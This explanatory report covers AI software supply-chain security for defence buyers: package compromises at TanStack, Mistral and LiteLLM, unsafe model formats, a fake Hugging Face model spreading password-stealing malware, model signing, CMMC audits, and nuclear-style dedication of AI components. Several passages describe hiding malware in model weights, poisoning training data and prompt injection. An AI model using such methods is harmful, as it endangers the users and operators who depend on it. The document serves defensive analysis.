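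Each of these packages came with a cryptographically valid build record that correctly named TanStack's source code and release process. Several news reports described the records as level 3, but SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) says that npm's built-in records reach only level 2 and that a level 3 service would have blocked the route the attackers took. SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending the scheme, but the level 3 rules do forbid both the contaminated store and the access to the signing credential. The article acknowledges that even level 3 would not show whether the source code was harmless. It adds that the release runs that published the malicious packages had ended in failure, a clue that buyers' standard tools do not check.

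The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral, a French AI developer. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to an affected developer's computer and found no impact on its main infrastructure. The attackers published malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. The JavaScript versions did not work, but the Python version stole credentials from any Linux machine that loaded it, until it was removed about three hours later. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that the source repository contained no commit and no release run for the malicious Python version. A customer who accepted only releases with a matching record in the repository would therefore have rejected it.

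Such attacks have continued. Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) describes one from July, in which attackers published five malicious package versions in roughly 90 minutes.

Two other precautions would have caught several of these attacks. One is to have an independent party rebuild the software from its source code on separate machines and compare the result with the supplier's. The other is to wait a few days (PyPI suggests three) before installing anything new, so that others have time to find any malware.

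| Attack | Time before discovery | Comparing the release with a clean rebuild | Waiting three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About eight months | Would expose it, but customers did not have the source code | Too short |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | Would show a difference, but honest XZ packages also differed from the source | Too short |
| npm, September 2025 | About a day | Would expose it | Would avoid most infected versions |
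| LiteLLM, 2026 | 79 minutes to first report | Would expose it | Would avoid it |
| TanStack, 2026 | Hours | Would expose it | Would avoid it |

Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and PyPI recommends an exception for those. A more basic weakness for an AI buyer is that waiting helps only if other people use the new version first. A three-day wait is useful for LiteLLM because thousands of people install each new version immediately. If the army is the only customer for the maintenance model, nobody else will discover a problem while it waits. The precaution still makes sense for the public packages on which the model's software depends.

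### Bills of materials

When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, every organisation that used AI software had to find out whether it was running the package, perhaps inside a component of something it had bought. A complete software bill of materials would show this. It lists each component with its version, supplier and usually its hash. The maintenance model's list would include the program that runs the weights and every public package it needs. The army could search it for LiteLLM in seconds, without waiting for the supplier to reply.

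Organisations without good records have more difficulty finding compromised software. Mistral told its customers to look for the malicious versions in installed software, stored copies of packages, deployment images and several kinds of configuration file. After the SolarWinds attack, GAO found that federal agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

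A bill of materials can be accurate on the day of delivery and wrong a week later, because many systems fetch the newest version of each public package whenever someone installs or rebuilds them. PyPI estimated from the LiteLLM attack that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was latest. Users downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times in two and a half hours, a period in which they would normally install the package about 260,000 times. For users who took the latest version, a bill of materials made in February would not have described what they were running in March. A *lock file* prevents this by fixing the exact version and hash of every package until someone deliberately changes it. An army that asks for a bill of materials should ask for the lock file too.

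The list is also only a claim by the supplier. A buyer can compare the hashes of listed components with the files it received, and can scan the package for software that the supplier left out. It can do much less to check the models and datasets on an AI bill of materials. If the company trained its model on a poorly checked collection of maintenance reports and left that collection off the list, the army could not reliably discover this from the weights. In October 2025, the eight-country guidance described AI bills of materials as still "emerging" and said that methods for tracking every change to a dataset were in development.

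### What is particular to model files

Many model files that can run hidden code are in pickle, a general-purpose format of the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an attacker can add malicious ones. Loading the model, even just to inspect it, may therefore run the attacker's code.

Safer formats remove this possibility. Safetensors, developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores a short description of each block of weights followed by the numbers, with no code for the computer to execute. The eight-country guidance recommends such formats, or loading software that accepts only weights, and states that they rarely have significant drawbacks. A buyer can write this requirement into a contract, and it is one of the easiest for a small supplier to meet.

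A safe format protects only a model's weights, and a model usually comes with other files. In May 2026 an unknown attacker uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face, with a description copied almost word for word from the real one. The instructions told users to run an included script, which on Windows installed software that stole passwords. The attacker named the step that fetched the malicious code as though it verified a checksum. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the imitation became the site's top trending item in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads.

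The attackers had probably inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the page, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The true number of victims is unknown. Popularity on a sharing site is poor evidence that a model is genuine. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, found six other repositories with almost the same script. They had been online since 24 April, 13 days before the company identified the imitation.

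An attacker can also hide pieces of malicious software in a model's weights, which antivirus programs may not scan. Another program has to extract and run the hidden pieces, so a safe format makes them harder to exploit but does not remove them. The eight-country guidance suggests scanning for them, or disrupting them by fine-tuning the model or deleting some of its weights, which often reduces the model's performance. Once the weights are changed, the supplier's signature no longer matches, and the army would have to sign and test the altered model as a new one.

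Signing a model works much as it does for other software, except that developers often split a large model into many files. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing such models. It hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. If someone replaces or removes a file, verification fails. The chip maker Nvidia already signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. For the maintenance model, one signature could cover the weights, the settings and the vocabulary file used to read text. The army should insist that it cover all three, because a changed settings file can alter a model's answers even when the weights are genuine.

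An independent rebuild is much less useful for weights than for ordinary software. The army could in principle repeat the company's fine-tuning from the same base model and data, but two such runs usually give slightly different weights, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The hashes will then differ even if nobody has tampered with anything. Repeating OpenAI's training of the base model would be far too expensive, and outsiders do not have the data. A buyer can ask for a clean rebuild of the program around the model, but for the weights it has to rely largely on the supplier's records.

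### Tracing one model back to another

To act on a warning about gpt-oss-20b, the army needs to know which of its products descend from that model.

Most public statements about a model's descent are unverified text written by the uploader. One of the six malicious repositories that HiddenLayer found was named as if it contained a version of Qwen, a Chinese model, trained to reason like Anthropic's Claude and converted for use on personal computers. Developers do make models this way, so the name looked plausible, but nothing on the page showed that the file derived from either model.

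A signed training record is much stronger evidence. If the company's record contains the base model's hash and OpenAI has published the same hash, the army has a documented link between the company's model and OpenAI's. The link is still only as reliable as whoever made the record. If the company trained the model on its own computers and wrote the record itself, it could have named any base model. Lying would be harder if an independent cloud service had run the training and signed the record.

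The army can also compare the weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, whereas two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights. A close match between the maintenance model and gpt-oss-20b would confirm the company's account without any records. Buyers can rarely make this comparison for chips or most commercial software, because they seldom have both the product and its parent in full. The method requires access to both sets of weights, so it does not work on a hosted model. It also misses *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model can pick up the other's behavior without sharing any of its weights.

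Suppose the maintenance model passes all these checks: its base model is genuine, its signature is valid, an independent service recorded its training, and its bill of materials is complete. The army then knows what it has and who made it, but not whether the model will leave a cracked rotor blade out of a summary. The records also wouldn't reveal poisoned training data, because a poisoned dataset has a valid hash like any other.

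Records of origin make the other evidence usable. A test result applies to a particular set of weights, and a hash lets the army confirm that it has received those exact weights. If the model later fails, the training record will also help investigators identify which dataset or base model caused the failure.

### How much organisations know about their AI supply chains

Many organisations that use AI appear to lack basic records. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, found that 78% of respondents had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. It also found that 28% had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems.

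Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered the survey, so these percentages correspond to 14 and five respondents. They answered before attending a workshop on AI supply-chain security, and some came from the same organisation, so they were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to more than nine-tenths. The respondents' employers included Microsoft, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group. Such companies probably know more about their suppliers than most buyers do, in which case the survey understates the problem.

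The report is more useful for identifying gaps. Many organisations use AI through another company's service, which hides the model's training data, maintenance and updates. Others outsource data labelling to contractors or crowdsourcing sites, which makes errors hard to trace. Automated development tools fetch public packages in the background, and different teams or vendors may maintain different stages. The attackers who hit LiteLLM and TanStack exploited this last gap. The report recommends AI bills of materials, continuous monitoring and cryptographic checks of authenticity, but it did not measure how often organisations use them or how accurate they are.

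Security products don't yet fill the gaps either. According to the eight-country guidance, a growing range of tools can address the risks it lists, but their effectiveness "can be hard to verify". A buyer that relies on a model scanner has to check the reliability of the scanner as well as the model. Adding such tools also adds suppliers that could be compromised, as in the LiteLLM attack, which began with a compromised security scanner.

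### Federal demands for suppliers' statements

After SolarWinds, the US government tried to make suppliers answer for how they develop software. The attack partly prompted President Biden's executive order of May 2021, which led to a new rule in September 2022. Under the rule, federal agencies had to obtain a statement from the producer before using certain third-party software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* reports that the White House approved a common form for the statement in March 2024. On this form, a company declared that it followed a set of secure development practices.

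The Trump administration ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. It had already withdrawn a plan to write the form into the government's procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Russell Vought, the White House budget director, argued that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and neglected insecure hardware. His memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), requires each agency to keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware and set its own requirements according to risk. Agencies may still use the old form, and they may also write contracts that require a bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, the bill of materials should describe the software actually running.

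"Unproven" is a fair description of the form. It was a *self-assessment*, a supplier's own statement that it meets a requirement, and SolarWinds could have signed one in good faith in March 2020 while intruders were altering its updates. The form was less clearly burdensome. SAFECode, an industry group whose members would have had reason to complain, did not find it especially so. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, SAFECode's executive director, Steve Lipner, objected mainly that the form covered only some of the practices the government itself recommends. He expected any organisation with a mature security programme to meet the full set almost automatically.

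The form was demanding for a start-up of 20 people, which may not have a mature security programme, and every agency required the same one. Such a company may now face a different questionnaire from each agency, or none at all. An agency can still get build records, lock files or signed models from a small AI supplier, but it has to know what to ask for and put it in the contract.

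## Self-assessment and outside audits of defence suppliers

The White House stopped requiring a common security statement from software suppliers in January 2026, but the Defense Department still requires its contractors to assess their own cybersecurity. There is unusually good evidence about how reliable these assessments are, because government auditors have checked some of them and found large errors. From 2019 the department built a programme of outside audits, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). On 13 July 2026 it suspended the most important part of the programme, four months before many contractors would have needed to pass an audit to win work.

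### What a supplier has to protect

The rules cover two kinds of information that a contractor may hold. *About CMMC*, a page from the DoD's chief information officer, defines *federal contract information* as non-public information that a contractor receives or produces under a contract, apart from simple items such as payment details. *Controlled unclassified information* (CUI), such as technical data with a military use, is more sensitive. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict who handles it.

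The company of 20 people that fine-tunes gpt-oss-20b to summarise helicopter maintenance reports may be handling CUI. If so, it has to protect the computers that store or process the reports, including the machines that train the model. It may also have to protect the finished weights, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data.

This duty comes from a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which has been standard in the department's contracts since 2016. Contractors that hold CUI must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirements fall into 14 categories, according to *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), a report by the department's inspector general. Some are technical, such as requiring a second proof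 of identity at login. Others concern staff training, locked buildings and plans for responding to an attack. The clause does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, so a start-up that sells the army the same package it sells everyone else may not have to meet any of these requirements.

Contractors must also pass the duty on to subcontractors that receive the information. This can leave out a company that matters a great deal to the model but doesn't receive the information. OpenAI never needs to see the maintenance reports, so the clause would not require it to account for how it trained or secured gpt-oss-20b.

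Firms that hold nothing sensitive can also face the clause's demands. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes prime contractors that impose all 110 requirements on small subcontractors whose current work involves no CUI, in case they need to share some later. An AI start-up that trained its model entirely on public data could therefore face the same demands as one that trained on Army records.

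### How the three levels work

The department scores compliance with NIST SP 800-171 by starting at 110 points and deducting one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance. A company that met none of the requirements would score −203. Contractors calculate their own scores and enter them in a department database.

CMMC set out who would check companies against existing security requirements, and how often. It added almost no new requirements for most companies. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels, based on how sensitive the information is.

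| Level | Information | Requirements | Check under the original plan | Check during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Outside audit every three years if the CUI is defence-related; otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | CUI in critical programmes | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government audit every three years | No Level 3 audits required |

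Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A firm that narrowly misses Level 2 can get a conditional pass but must close the remaining gaps within 180 days. Level 1 allows no grace period.

The outside audit in the table is a *third-party assessment*, a check by an organisation that is neither the supplier nor the buyer. For Level 2, the supplier chooses and pays a private assessment organisation. The assessors read policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures.

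### The evidence against self-assessment

DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) examined ten universities and companies that did military research and found that all ten fell short. Four did not enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity. Five had no automated controls on removable media such as USB drives, three were slow to find and fix vulnerabilities, and two had not encrypted workstation hard drives.

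All ten contractors failed at least one check, but the audit's summary lists only 22 failures across eight areas, or about two per contractor, so most contractors passed most of the checks. Ten is also a small sample. Even if the auditors had picked the contractors at random, the result would be compatible with a failure rate as low as about 74% among all contractors. However, the auditors looked only at requirements they considered critical, and a single weakness can be enough to let a thief in.

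The contractors had promised in their contracts to meet the standard, but the department's contracting officers had not verified that they did. A rule from late 2020 required officers to check, but only for new contracts and extensions. The inspector general asked the department to use its existing powers to check older contracts too. The department's head of contracting policy refused at first, citing the administrative and financial burden.

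The 2022 audit fits a pattern. Between 2018 and 2023 the inspector general published five audits covering 29 contractors. One of these audits dealt with AI data and technology at two firms. In all five, contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance. The audits led to 116 recommendations, and 24 were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

These audits mostly show what happens when nobody checks a promise, but two fraud cases give better evidence about the scores companies assign themselves. LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provides logistics services to the Navy, gave itself a perfect 110. Government assessors audited it in 2024 and scored it −170, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). It had lost 280 of the 313 points a company can lose. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported 104.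 An outside audit scored it −142 and found that it had not met 78% of the requirements, or about 86 of 110. MORSECORP admitted that it kept reporting 104 after receiving that result, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

The government pursued both companies under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly bills it falsely. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf, and MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in March 2025 after such a suit. LOGZONE paid $507,144 in June 2026. Lollar's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* describes a settlement of about $420,000 by the machining firm Swiss Automation over how it protected technical drawings. Honeywell Aerospace, a large company, agreed in September 2026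 to pay just over $2 million, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*.

These settlements show that a self-assessment score can be wrong by almost the full range of the scale, and that the error can go on for years. LOGZONE's alleged failures ran from May 2021 to March 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Prosecutors choose the worst cases, so the settlements can't show how often self-assessments are wrong.

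Honest suppliers can also get their self-assessments wrong. The Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessment organisations, has to meet NIST SP 800-171 itself. In its August 2026 comments to the department, it conceded that its self-assessments had "lacked the necessary rigor", which it discovered only through a practice audit and then the government's audit (The Cyber AB, 2026). It blamed a conflict of interest found in most companies, where the staff who run the network also report on its condition, and each fault they report may look like their own failure. In a start-up of 20, the person who set up the servers may well fill in the assessment too.

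### The long road to outside audits

The department first announced CMMC in 2019 and issued an interim rule in September 2020. After about 750 public comments, it began an internal review in March 2021, according to the Federal Register (2024). Small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers, objected especially to the cost of outside audits. The department finalised a simpler version in October 2024.

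The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Outside audits for Level 2 were to start in November 2026 and government audits for Level 3 in November 2027. The whole programme was to be in force by November 2028.

An audit of this kind removes one weakness that the MORSECORP case exposed, where the company learned its true score from an outside auditor but kept the old one on file with the government. Under CMMC, the assessment organisation uploads the results to a department system itself, so a supplier can't withhold a bad result. Each assessment organisation must also pass a government audit of its own network before it can examine anyone else's.

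The supplier still picks and pays the assessor, which gives assessors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. The Cyber AB can discipline assessors under a code of conduct. Its comments also suggest that companies can prepare more for the assessor than for an attacker. To pass its own audit, it wrote risk assessments to match the wording of the requirements and the keywords assessors looked for, and it judged much of this paperwork excessive for its security value.

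### What an audit costs

The department estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first Level 2 audit and the accompanying affirmation. About $31,000 of this goes to the assessment organisation, and the rest covers the company's own work in preparing, assembling documents and taking part. CSIS points out that the estimate leaves out the security measures themselves, such as new login systems, encryption, separate servers for CUI and staff to monitor them. The department excluded these on the grounds that contractors had already been required to have them for years.

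The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, estimated the total cost at up to about $594,000. CSIS reports this estimate without showing how much would go on equipment, staff or the audit. It is also an upper figure, so it is a poor guide to what a typical firm would pay.

For the 20-person model company, $102,000 is about $5,100 per employee, and $594,000 is nearly $30,000 per employee. A firm seeking its first defence contract would have to spend this money before it could compete, while established contractors with compliant networks would not. Contractors reimbursed for their costs may be able to recover some of the expense, but those on fixed-price contracts have to include it in later bids. Grants or shared secure computing could reduce the burden.

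A penalty alone may not persuade a firm to comply. If the SBA's upper estimate applied to LOGZONE, the company's settlement was smaller than the cost of full compliance. That comparison leaves out LOGZONE's legal fees and the damage to its reputation, and settling did not excuse it from future compliance. But most companies with inflated scores probably never face a government audit.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, cited a much larger sum when she announced the suspension. She told reporters that SBA findings suggested the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Spread over 100,000 firms, this is $70,000 each per year. A $102,000 audit every three years costs only $34,000 a year, so the $7 billion probably includes a good deal of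 security spending that the contract clause already required.

### Whether there are enough auditors

In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. Davies compared about 100 assessment organisations with the more than 100,000 companies that would need an outside audit, and concluded that small firms could not all comply by November 2026.

If 100 organisations split 100,000 firms equally, each would have 1,000 clients. Certificates last three years, so each organisation would have to complete about 333 audits a year, or more than one every working day. The number of assessors is an even tighter limit. Each audit needs at least three certified assessors, so 633 assessors could form 211 teams, and each team would have to complete about 158 audits a year, or three a week.

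By August 2026 supply had grown to over 110 organisations and over 1,100 assessors, according to the Cyber AB, enough for roughly 370 teams. To audit 100,000 firms every three years, each team would still need to complete about 90 audits a year, and each audit covers 320 objectives. Assessors had issued only about 2,000 certificates since early 2025, or around 1,300 a year, and the three-year cycle would require about 25 times that rate. The Cyber AB expects capacity to be sufficient by the end of 2028.

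The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assessors, because few companies had to hold a certificate before November 2026 and many had put off getting one. The plan also spread the requirement over three years, and a company would have needed to pass only when it competed for a covered contract. Even so, the shortage of assessors looks real. GAO had warned of it in March, when it found that the department had no documented plan for handling one. Officials told GAO they could issue waivers.

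The department's own rules cause part of the limit. Assessors must pass a government background investigation that takes several months, although contractors' employees handle CUI every day without one. The Cyber AB proposed replacing the investigation with a commercial check and cutting the minimum team from three people to two. The smaller team size alone would allow 50% more teams.

### The suspension and the arguments over it

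On 13 July 2026 Davies and Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, suspended the second phase and all later milestones. The department also had to remove requirements for outside audits from active solicitations and contracts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). The contract clause, the 110 requirements and the self-assessments stayed in force, along with a limited number of government audits.

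Duffey argued that the pause would stop the requirements from forcing companies out of the market when the department needed them most. Davies objected to the audits themselves, saying at a conference in September that compliance is only a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She also complained that CMMC covers data but not the machinery on a manufacturer's production line.

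Her criticism of one-off checks is sound, but it applies equally to the Level 2 self-assessments that remain. These also happen once every three years, and nobody outside the company has to look at them. If networks change too quickly for an audit every three years to be useful, a self-assessment on the same schedule has the same problem.

The department can rely on suppliers' statements, inspect suppliers itself or have third parties inspect them. The Cyber AB argued for third parties because relying on suppliers' statements had failed even with the threat of fraud suits, and the department could never build a large enough inspectorate of its own. The Cyber AB has an interest in this conclusion, since its job is to accredit the third parties, but the inspector general's audits support its claim about suppliers' statements. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government,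 had earlier called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity".

The Cyber AB also pointed out that about 80% of its assessment organisations are small businesses that have met the same 110 requirements. Small firms can therefore comply, but these firms specialise in cybersecurity. A machine shop, or an AI start-up whose engineers specialise in training models, would find it harder.

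GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose, which was to verify that companies do what they have promised, but it did not test whether outside audits improve security. Suspending outside audits for everyone goes further than any waiver. A shortage of auditors is a good reason to audit the riskiest suppliers first, but a weaker reason to audit almost nobody. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, also opposed loosening the standard.

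The pause could also worsen the shortage that helped to justify it. Assessment firms had spent their own money on training and certification, expecting work from November 2026. The Cyber AB warned that they might not survive another long wait for new rules.

### What the review found

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme, and Davies promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). It also asked companies for their views, including how to make better use of self-assessment. In September Davies said it had received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which favoured the pause and some level of reform. That figure combines two opinions, since a company can want cheaper audits without wanting them to stop.

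In late October, news reports based on internal department summaries gave more detail. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a company that sells CMMC services, relays the reports' main points. The summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside audits. Most of these burdens come from the 110 requirements, which the suspension left in place.

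The task force outlined several short- and medium-term options, including more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and credit for audits a company has already passed under other schemes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). It also discussed restarting outside audits on a narrower scale. At the end of October there were no approved changes and no new date.

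Better marking would especially help AI suppliers. A company that fine-tunes a model on thousands of Army documents needs to know which ones are CUI before it decides where to train. If the markings are inconsistent, the company must either treat every document as CUI or risk making a false statement.

### The plan to extend the regime to AI

Congress had already decided to build AI security rules on top of this system. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to write a security framework for companies that develop, store or host AI for it. The framework must address poisoned training data, tampering, theft and other supply-chain risks. Where feasible, the department should write it as an extension of existing schemes such as CMMC, and then put it into contracts.

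Section 1512 concerns the department's own practice. It calls for a department-wide policy on securing AI systems throughout their life. The threats it lists include altered models, attacks through suppliers and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. Section 1532 covers banned foreign AI, and Section 1533 covers assessing models.

The section 1512 policy was due by 16 June 2026, with a report to Congress by 31 August. An update on the section 1513 framework was also due on 16 June. It is unclear whether the department met these dates, because both reports go to congressional committees and the act does not require anyone to publish them.

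Twenty-seven days after the June deadline, the department suspended the outside audits that the AI framework was supposed to extend. The department can still write AI security requirements, but until audits resume it would have to rely largely on suppliers' own word that they comply. Suppliers would also be more likely to make honest mistakes with the AI requirements, which would be new and less familiar than the 110 existing ones.

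### What a certificate covers

If the audits return and the helicopter-report company passes at Level 2, the army will have good evidence that, on the day of the audit, the company controlled access to the maintenance reports, encrypted them, monitored its network and had a plan for responding to an intrusion. These measures also make it harder for an intruder to alter the training data or steal the key used to sign the finished model.

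This protection against tampering is partly a side effect, because NIST SP 800-171 exists to keep information confidential. The audit covers the systems involved in protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), so assessors may never examine a signing key or final model that the company keeps on a separate network with no CUI. A major change to the audited network requires a complete new audit, but replacing the model the company sells does not necessarily require one.

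None of the 14 categories in the standard concerns the quality of what a supplier makes. Assessors don't ask how the company chose its training data, how often the model omits a fault from a summary or whether a new version performs worse than the last. EdgeRunner's researchers discovered their model's refusals by asking it questions, but CMMC auditors don't question models. A supplier's score therefore doesn't show how well its model works, whether that score is 110 or −170.

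## How nuclear, aviation and medical buyers approve commercial parts

The audits that the Defense Department suspended examine how a supplier protects information, whereas US nuclear plants start by examining the product. A plant may buy a relay or a circuit board from a company with no nuclear experience and install it in a safety system, but someone first has to verify the properties that safety depends on. The industry calls this procedure *commercial-grade dedication*.

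Nuclear plants use commercial-grade dedication because too few companies qualify as suppliers by the normal route. A supplier of safety parts must ordinarily follow Appendix B, federal quality rules from 1970 that cover design, purchasing, testing and record-keeping. NEI's *Utilization of ISO 9001 and Other Non-nuclear Suppliers for Safety-related Applications* (2025), guidance from the nuclear industry's trade association, attributes the shortage to plant closures early this century and the cost of maintaining a special quality programme for a shrinking market. Dedication lets plants use other suppliers' parts in safety roles. According to *Commercial-Grade Dedication*, a page from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, a dedicated item counts as equivalent to one made under Appendix B.

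### From the safety function to the critical characteristics

*Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*, the manual NRC inspectors use, sets out the steps for approving a part. Engineers first identify the part's safety function and the conditions in which it must perform. For example, a relay might have to switch on a backup cooling pump, even during an earthquake. They then study the maker's technical data, other users' experience and, where necessary, the ways the part could fail.

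From this they list the item's *critical characteristics*, the properties of design, material and performance that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that it will perform its safety function. For the relay, these might include its switching voltage, its switching speed and whether its contacts stay closed when the relay is shaken. Each characteristic needs a pass mark and a method of verification. Engineers must also identify any characteristic that nobody can check after delivery, so that someone can check it during manufacture.

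"Reasonable assurance" does not specify a failure rate. The NRC explains it as controlling or verifying the work that affects an item's quality, to an extent that matches the item's importance to safety. A dedicated relay therefore comes with evidence that someone checked the right things, but not necessarily an estimate of how often it will fail.

### Four ways to verify a characteristic

Buyers carry out *special tests and inspections* after the item arrives. They can measure the relay, examine its markings and switch it at the lowest voltage it will receive in use. They can test only a few relays from a batch if they have evidence that the batch is uniform. Otherwise they may have to test every one. The NRC does not consider a matching part number and a supplier's certificate enough on their own.

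A *commercial-grade survey* is a visit to a supplier to check whether it controls specific critical characteristics of a product, so it is much narrower than a cybersecurity audit. The surveyors need to understand the item. They watch the supplier apply its controls to the same or similar products, and the buyer then writes those controls into the purchase order. A plant can use another organisation's survey only if it covers the characteristics that matter for the plant's own use. A survey can't be the sole basis for acceptance if the supplier has no documented quality controls or doesn't follow them.

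In *source verification*, the buyer's inspector watches the work at the factory or test laboratory before the item ships. This suits characteristics that can't be inspected once the item is finished. The buyer can set *hold points*, where production stops until the inspector has seen what they need to see.

The buyer can also use the item's *performance record*, but only alongside another method. Industry-wide results must relate directly to the critical characteristic and the intended safety use. For example, ten years of reliable service in a bakery would be little evidence of how a relay behaves in an earthquake.

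### Who is responsible for the result

The organisation that performs the dedication is legally responsible for it, whether that is the manufacturer, a specialist company or the plant itself. It must evaluate any departure from the requirements, report defects, control its sub-suppliers and keep records that an auditor can follow. A plant that does its own dedication takes on many duties that would otherwise belong to the vendor, while the ordinary company that made the relay takes on few. AI buyers could use this arrangement to make one named organisation responsible for the claim that a component is fit for a particular job.

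Plants and their suppliers have sometimes dedicated parts poorly. The NRC's manual refers to five notices about problems with dedication, issued between 1989 and 2016. The earliest concerned poorly dedicated parts that could have disabled a whole safety system through a shared fault. The notices show that the procedure depends on engineers choosing the right characteristics to check, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

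The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes an optional alternative to Appendix B for plants that copy a reactor already built and operated elsewhere. For these plants, it might end the NRC's own oversight of suppliers, on the grounds that the agency examined the designs and manufacturing methods at the first plant. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026, and the public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal's reasoning suits parts whose design stays fixed, such as a pump, but an AI model retrained between the first plant and the second would need to be examined again.

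### Digital equipment and software

The nuclear industry's main guideline on dedication is the *Guideline for the Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Items in Nuclear Safety-Related Applications* (2014), published by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund. An earlier EPRI guideline for digital equipment, written in 1996 and accepted by the NRC in 1997, added *dependability* to the physical and performance characteristics that engineers already checked. Dependability covers how carefully the developers worked, how the equipment handles faults, and how the maker controls versions and reports problems. Tests on delivery reveal only part of this, so the buyer also has to examine the development process.

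Small buyers struggle to examine a software company's process, and large software companies may refuse to let them. In 2022 the NRC accepted a partial substitute, allowing an independent certificate under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, to replace a survey of the supplier when the buyer is checking dependability. In 2017 it had separately accepted a guideline for commercial programs that engineers use to design and analyse plants. Appendix B does not explicitly mention software quality, but the proposed alternative would write it into the regulation.

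The NRC has also reviewed its guidance for gaps concerning AI and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, found its guidance on safety-related software adequate for AI, though it might need additions. That judgement seems generous if it means that a plant could dedicate an AI model the same way it dedicates a relay. NRC slides list other possible gaps, including pre-start-up testing programmes that may omit AI and rules on periodic testing and monitoring.

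### Applying the procedure to an image-recognition model

Suppose a plant wants to buy an image-recognition model from a company of 20 people. Cameras watch a pipe room that is too radioactive for regular visits. The model has to raise an alarm when steam or water escapes, so that operators can close a valve. If nothing else would warn them in time, the alarm is a safety function, and the plant would need a list something like this:

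| Critical characteristic | Tests on delivery | Supplier survey | Source verification | Performance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file is the approved version | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| The model detects an agreed share of leaks above a set size | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| False alarms stay below an agreed rate | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| The alarm sounds within ten seconds on the plant's computer | Yes | No | No | No |
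| The system reports a fault if a camera freezes or goes dark | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| The training images carry correct labels | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| The supplier changes nothing without notice | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| The model responds correctly to anything that could happen in the room | No | No | No | No |

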